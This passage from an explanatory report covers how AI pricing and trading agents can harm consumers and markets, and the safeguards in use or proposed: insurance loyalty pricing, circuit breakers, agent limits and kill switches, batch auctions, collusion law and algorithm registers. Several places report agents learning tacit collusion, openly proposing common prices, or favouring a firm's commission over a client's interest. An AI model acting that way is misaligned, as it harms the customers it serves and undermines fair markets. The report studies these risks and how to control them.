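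There don't appear to be any published trials of these tools. The success rates that companies advertise would not be enough to show whether the tools help. A tool that won 80% of its Medicare Advantage appeals would do no better than the average appeal already does. A more useful measure would be how many more patients get their money when they have the tool, including those who would otherwise have given up. The success rate might also fall if more people appealed weaker cases, or if insurers began using AI to answer the appeal letters.

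### Charging loyal customers more

Insurers' models can also cost people money before they make a claim. Suppose two drivers each cost a British insurer £300 a year in claims on average, but only the first compares prices. At a renewal price of £330, the first driver has a 90% chance of staying and the second 98%. At £400, those chances fall to 20% and 90%. Raising the price therefore cuts the insurer's expected profit on the first driver from £27 to £20, but increases it on the second from about £29 to £90. So the insurer charges the first driver £330 and the second £400, although their risk is the same.

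A model can learn from past renewals which customers are likely to accept a price increase. Charging those customers more is another harm that one insurer's tool can cause without responding to a rival's model. Competition still affects who benefits, because insurers use some of the profit from loyal customers to offer discounts to new ones.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found in 2020 that home and car insurers used complex pricing techniques to identify customers who were likely to renew, and raised their prices each year. In 2018, about six million customers were paying high prices for their level of risk. They would have saved £1.2 billion in total, or about £200 each, if they had paid the average price for that risk.

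Since January 2022, insurers have had to offer renewing customers a price no higher than an equivalent new customer would pay through the same sales channel. In the example, an insurer that quotes new customers £330 can charge the loyal customer no more than £330. The regulator predicted that customers would save £4.2 billion over ten years. People who switched every year may lose out as introductory discounts shrink.

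### Better predictions can break up the pool

The British ban doesn't stop insurers from charging more for a higher risk, and better models let them sort customers into narrower risk groups. Suppose 900 homes cost £100 a year each in claims and 100 homes near a river cost £1,100 each. To cover claims alone, an insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge everyone £200.

Now suppose a rival has a model that can distinguish the safer homes from the riverside ones, and it offers the safer homes' owners insurance for £150. If all 900 switch, the first insurer keeps only the riverside homes and loses £900 on each. It has to raise the premium for those homes to £1,100, stop insuring them or buy a similar model. Once both insurers have such a model and compete for the safer homes, the owners of those homes pay about £100 each. They save £90,000 in total, and the riverside owners pay that much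 more.

This harm comes from competition between the insurers. Neither could go on charging everyone £200 once the other could identify the safer homes, even if both preferred to share the risk. More accurate prices do make insurance affordable for some low-risk people and reward owners who fit a flood barrier, but nobody can reduce a risk that comes from their age or an inherited disease.

American law forbids HealthCare.gov insurers from charging sick people more. Since these insurers can't use better predictions of illness to set a person's premium, they may have more reason to save money by paying out less on claims.

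### Have competing models raised premiums?

Competing pricing models might also learn to collude tacitly, as simulated sellers have done, but no published study appears to show that this has raised insurance premiums. The evidence from German petrol stations doesn't transfer easily to insurance. A petrol station posts one price for everyone and knows what its fuel cost, whereas an insurer quotes different prices to different customers and may not learn what a policy cost until a year later, which makes a rival's price cut harder to recognise and punish.

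Comparison websites make this easier, because an insurer can request quotes for invented customers to track its rivals' prices. Many American states require insurers to file their prices with a regulator, which slows price changes but often lets competitors see them. Researchers could repeat the petrol-station comparison if they knew when each insurer adopted a learned pricing model. Higher premiums alone would be weak evidence, because storms, accidents and repair costs also raise them.

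## Which safeguards protect people, and how well do they work?

People are best protected against market crashes and least protected against agents that are better than their own. American exchanges now limit how far a share's price can move within minutes, which prevents most sales at absurd prices. But these limits worked badly in August 2015, and many investors sold far too cheaply. Laws on collusion and manipulation often require an agreement or intent, which may be missing when agents learn to collude or manipulate. Public agents and equal budgets for agents are still only proposals.

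### Price bands on 24 August 2015

The price bands that exchanges adopted after the flash crash would have helped the saver on 6 May 2010. With the carmaker at $50, nobody could have bought her shares below $47.50 until the five-minute average price fell, so she could not have sold at $25 within moments. The bands deal with errors and brief shortages of buyers, while the accompanying trading pauses let prices adjust to real news, according to the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019). The SEC approved the system as a trial in 2012 and made it permanent in April 2019, with periodic reviews (Federal Register, 2020).

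The system of pausing trading in individual shares and funds had its hardest test on Monday 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy set off heavy selling. According to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), E-mini futures had already fallen to their 5% limit before share trading opened at 9:30. The most heavily traded fund that follows the S&P 500 was down 7.8% by 9:35 and back above its opening price by 9:40. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). Of these pauses, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products (mostly funds), an average of more than three each.

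A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it owns, because arbitrage firms trade one against the other. This is hard when the shares aren't trading. By 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, and offers to buy and sell exchange-traded products near the current price were more than 90% below normal. Late openings can't fully explain the price swings, though, because a fund that follows the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly even though Nasdaq's shares had all opened on time.

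One financial adviser told InvestmentNews that his clients lost $5.5 million in three minutes. He had placed stop-loss orders 15% below the market, but they executed at about 30% below. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports that the SEC's staff listed market orders among the causes of the rout. An SEC committee discussed restricting the order types open to private investors and moving away from pausing trading in single shares, according to Reuters' *SEC Considers New Trading Rules* (2016). The New York Stock Exchange stopped accepting stop orders in 2016, but brokers can still handle them for customers. A later change to how paused shares reopen should reduce repeated pauses, according to Markets Media's *SEC moves amend circuit breaker rules*.

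A separate circuit breaker stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous close. It did not trigger that morning. The official index had fallen only 5.2%, although its shares had lost about 8% at that morning's prices, according to the summary of the SEC's study in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The index used Friday's closing price for each share until the New York exchange opened trading in it.

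### Four market-wide halts in March 2020

The market-wide circuit breaker triggered four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On 16 March it stopped trading one second after the market opened. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by the exchanges and FINRA, concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm. Prices became steadier soon after each reopening, and every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

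The reviewers were largely judging their own rules, with advice from large trading firms. Three of the four halts also began within six minutes of the opening, when prices are usually least steady, so some calming would probably have happened anyway. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compared share trading around the halts and found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose just after trading resumed. But trading volume rose too, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. Someone who had to sell then might therefore have paid more to trade but found more buyers.

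Halts could also make a fall worse if traders rush to sell before trading stops. Economists call this the magnet effect. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the 7% trigger. WFE, the trade body for the world's exchanges, found instead that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. Four halts in ten days, all in the same panic, are too few to settle the question.

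The halts also took effect later in the futures market. CME Group's staff stopped futures trading by hand after hearing about each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which some 4,400 contracts changed hands.

### Limits on agents, and kill switches

A circuit breaker reacts to prices, so it can only act after they have moved. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the exchange's circuit breaker never triggered when a false headline made the agents sell, whereas limits outside the language model removed nearly all of the agents' effect on the price. Such a limit is an ordinary program between the model and the exchange that might, for example, block any order above a certain size, whatever reason the model gives.

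Suppose a brokerage lets each of the 400 agents in that simulation sell at most 50 shares every four minutes. Selling 300 shares would take about 24 minutes instead of four, and by the formula used earlier, the price would fall by about $1 instead of $5.80. The limit hurts the saver when bad news is true, because she sells more slowly than investors whose agents have no limit.

A limit can also stop an agent from trading once it has lost, say, 3%. Unlike a stop-loss order at 3%, this limit doesn't add another sale to a falling market. But it leaves the customer with shares that may fall further, so she needs a way to take over from the agent.

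The SEC's Market Access Rule requires brokers to check orders against preset limits. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* lists the rule among the main recent improvements. It was already in force in 2012 but did not prevent Knight Capital's loss when the firm's software failed. The SEC later fined the firm $12 million for inadequate controls.

A brokerage can limit its own customers' agents but not a rival's. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe this as a general problem. An organisation that runs every agent can change any of them, but organisations that share a market need common rules, and on the open internet there may be nobody in charge.

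The Bank of England is studying safeguards that would cover a whole market. In her June speech, Breeden said its simulations could explore whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. The simulations could also explore whether agents' goals should include public policy objectives. The Bank has not adopted any of these measures. Since 2018, European firms that trade by algorithm have had to be able to cancel all their own orders at once, but that power does not extend to the rest of the market.

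A market-wide off switch could stop thousands of similar agents from selling, which no single firm can do. But it would also stop people who need cash from selling, and switching off only the AI agents might remove buyers as well as sellers. Someone would also have to decide within minutes that AI was at fault. After the 2010 crash, regulators took nearly five months to publish their findings.

### Auctions instead of races

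The best-known proposal for reducing losses to faster traders is to stop rewarding small speed advantages. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim (2015) proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, perhaps one every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect sealed orders, ignore which arrived first, and fill as many as it could at a single price.

In the earlier example, a market maker is offering the carmaker's shares at $50.01 when the futures jump and the shares become worth $50.06. The market maker would usually have time to cancel the offer before the next auction. If it didn't, several fast traders would have to outbid one another for the shares. The price would rise to about $50.06, so the market maker would lose little or nothing.

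If auctions were held at intervals of τ, a trader's speed advantage of δ would matter only for news arriving in a window of length δ near the end of each interval, or a fraction δ/τ of all news. With an auction every 100 milliseconds, the 10-microsecond lead that can decide a race in London would matter for one news item in 10,000.

Budish and colleagues also showed why more speed doesn't end the race. They measured brief price gaps between E-minis and a fund that follows the same index. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011 as traders got faster, but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

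No large Western exchange has fully tested their design. Taiwan's stock exchange ran auctions every few seconds until March 2020, then switched to continuous trading. The switch came during the pandemic panic, so a simple comparison of trading costs before and after it would be misleading. Cboe, an exchange company, has offered auctions of up to 100 milliseconds in Europe since 2015, but they run alongside continuous trading, so traders can still race elsewhere.

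Exchanges have little reason to switch voluntarily, because they sell fast connections to the firms that race. An exchange that switched alone might also lose traders who want to buy in one market and sell in another at the same moment, which would reduce its liquidity. The saver would gain little, since the races cost her only cents. Most of the gains would go to large funds and to market makers that are slower than the snipers.

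### Why learned collusion can escape the law

American law against price-fixing generally requires an agreement between competitors. A firm may legally watch a rival's price and match it, and Dou and colleagues' speculators colluded without an agreement. Laws against manipulation are similarly hard to apply to AI agents because they can require intent. American law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it, but an agent's developer may have intended only to make a profit.

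European market-abuse rules are better suited to learned behaviour because they also cover trades and orders that give false signals or push a price to an artificial level, and regulators can impose civil penalties without proving intent. But someone must still show that a signal was false or a price artificial, which may be hard in a bubble built by learning agents because every purchase is real.

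Prompers, Ford and Plötz, lawyers at the firm Linklaters, argue that a company can't escape liability by saying that an algorithm made the decision. They expect regulators to ask whether the company could have predicted or prevented the result. This approach would help in cases like the vending-machine simulation, where an agent openly proposed common prices. It would help less with tacit collusion, where the harder problem is showing that anyone broke the law.

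California's 2025 law on pricing algorithms, Assembly Bill 325, took effect in January 2026. It covers any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. Companies may not use such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, nor may they coerce others into adopting the prices it recommends. The law also makes it easier to start a lawsuit, because the person suing no longer has to present facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the companies acted independently.

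This fits landlords who all send their rents to one software company and follow its advice. It probably doesn't apply to two firms that each train their own agent and never share data. It is less clear whether it applies to two sellers who ask the same language model what to charge and both mention their rivals' prices.

In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed banning pricing algorithms based on their behaviour, whether or not their owners had agreed to collude. An inspector could force one agent to cut its price in a simulator and see whether the others punished it, much as Calvano and Dou did in their experiments. This test would miss collusion through "artificial stupidity", which involves no punishment. It might also wrongly flag a shop that matches every price cut, and so discourage the competition it was meant to protect.

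### Conflicts of interest in investment software

An American investment adviser already owes its clients a fiduciary duty, and a broker must act in a customer's best interest when it makes a recommendation. But a company that supplies a general-purpose agent may be neither. Even where a duty exists, as in the Schwab case, clients can wait years for compensation.

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a stricter rule for the software that brokers and advisers use with investors. Firms would have had to check the software for conflicts of interest and eliminate or neutralize any that put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's. Disclosing them would not have been enough. For example, the brokerage whose agent counted a $100 commission when choosing the saver's fund would have had to take the commission out of the calculation.

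The industry objected that the definition of covered technology was broad enough to include a spreadsheet, and that small advisers would struggle to pay for the checks. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The proposal addressed the right problem, because the "Sponsored" labels changed little in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. A narrower version might cover only software that chooses or promotes investments for a customer. But the proposal applied to brokers and advisers, so it might not have covered an outside agent that a customer connects to her account.

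### Human review of insurance decisions

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it assesses risks or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. Insurers must assess how the systems could affect people's rights before using them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. The high-risk category doesn't include car or home insurance or the handling of claims. The rules also don't stop an insurer from charging more for a risk it has predicted correctly.

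Several American states have focused on claims instead. Since January 2025, a California law has allowed only a doctor or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. If an insurer uses AI, the software must consider the patient's own medical history and can't rely only on data about groups, such as how long similar patients stayed in care.

Such rules cover only some denials. Insurers rarely cite medical necessity when they deny claims in HealthCare.gov plans, and state laws generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage or to employers that pay their workers' claims themselves. A doctor can also approve denials in seconds. Spending ten minutes reviewing each of Cigna's 300,000 denials would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 150 doctors working full time for two months. At an assumed $150 an hour, each review would have cost $25, some of which would have been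 passed on in premiums.

A review costing $25 also does little to change the insurer's incentive, because each wrong denial in the earlier example saved it $884 on average. Fining the insurer for each denial that a patient overturned would change that incentive directly, but patients overturn so few that the fine would have to be about $9,500 to be effective. An insurer facing fines that large might approve wasteful treatment to avoid them, and charge everyone for it.

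### A basic agent for everyone

None of these rules gives the saver a better agent. A government or charity could offer everyone a free one that takes no commissions. It would most help people who now have no representation, such as debtors who never reply to a lawsuit. But it would still be worse than the best commercial agents, and taxpayers or donors would have to keep paying for improvements. If millions of people traded through the same agent, the resulting model monoculture would also make crashes more likely.

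Credentials could help people deal with unfamiliar agents. A credential is a digitally signed statement that might confirm whom an agent acts for or that it has passed a test. Tying a credential to a real person would make it harder to swap identities, as the dishonest sellers did in Karten and colleagues' car market. It would also reduce privacy and could exclude people who lack the right documents.

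*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes markets in which every user's agent starts with the same amount of a special currency and bids for shared resources such as computing power. An agent that gives way to another can receive some of the currency and spend it on something its user cares about more. The result should pass the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's envy test, meaning that nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

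Suppose the saver and a neighbour each have 100 credits to bid for two slots on a shared computer. The morning slot is worth 80 credits to her and 70 to him, and the evening slot is worth 40 to her and 60 to him. If she pays 30 for the morning and he pays 10 for the evening, neither would want to swap slots and remaining credits. Her slot and remaining 70 credits are worth 150 to her, while his would be worth only 130 to her. His slot and remaining 90 credits are worth 150 to him, while hers would be worth 140 to him.

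If his agent bids badly and pays 45 for the evening, he has 115 in total and would rather have her 140. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that better agents may bid more effectively even when everybody starts with the same amount. The auction also leaves out people without agents unless somebody adds a way to represent them. It is better suited to resources that a community already shares than to a stock exchange, where people bring their own, very unequal, amounts of money.

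### Registering and licensing algorithms

Several of these safeguards would work better if regulators knew which agents were operating. In *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, Chiodo and Müller (2025) propose a register of important algorithms that records who controls each one, where it operates and how it behaves. They also propose licensing people or companies that develop or deploy algorithms, and requiring automatic shutoffs for systems that interact.

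Their argument for an incomplete register is that *N* systems can form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs. A hundred systems form 4,950 pairs and 90 form 4,005, so registering 10% of the systems deals with 19% of the possible interactions. They assume that every pair is equally dangerous and that a registered system no longer causes trouble. An accurate entry for the fund company's program in 2010 would have listed that it sold 9% of trading volume, but would not have warned anyone that buyers would disappear at 2:45.

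The shutoff has a similar difficulty. Chiodo and Müller suggest that a limit of $1 million of trades a minute could have saved Knight Capital. But Knight normally handled about a tenth of American share trading, or tens of millions of dollars a minute, so that limit would have stopped its normal trading. A better shutoff might have compared the firm's growing positions with those it expected to hold.

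Parts of the proposal already exist in finance. European firms must tell their regulator that they trade by algorithm, and since 2017 the people who design trading algorithms at American brokerages have had to pass an exam. Under rules India adopted in 2025, brokers must register the algorithms they offer to private investors and the fast ones that customers write themselves. The Indian rules are too new for anyone to know whether registration prevents losses.

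Firms resist revealing how their algorithms work. In 2015 the CFTC proposed rules that would have given it access to trading firms' source code. The firms objected that this would endanger their trade secrets, and the CFTC withdrew the plan in 2020. The code might reveal little about how a learned agent works anyway.

Compliance costs can also protect large firms from competition. If registration cost $200,000 a year, a company with $1 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.02% of it on registration, while one with $1 million would spend 20%. Fewer companies might then offer agents, leaving customers with less choice and more of them using the same models.

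Chiodo and Müller would limit this burden by registering only the systems with the largest scale or risk. But in Wang and Saxena's simulation, hundreds of small agents caused a crash by acting alike. A threshold applied to each account separately would miss them, so a regulator would have to count all the accounts running on one model as a single system.
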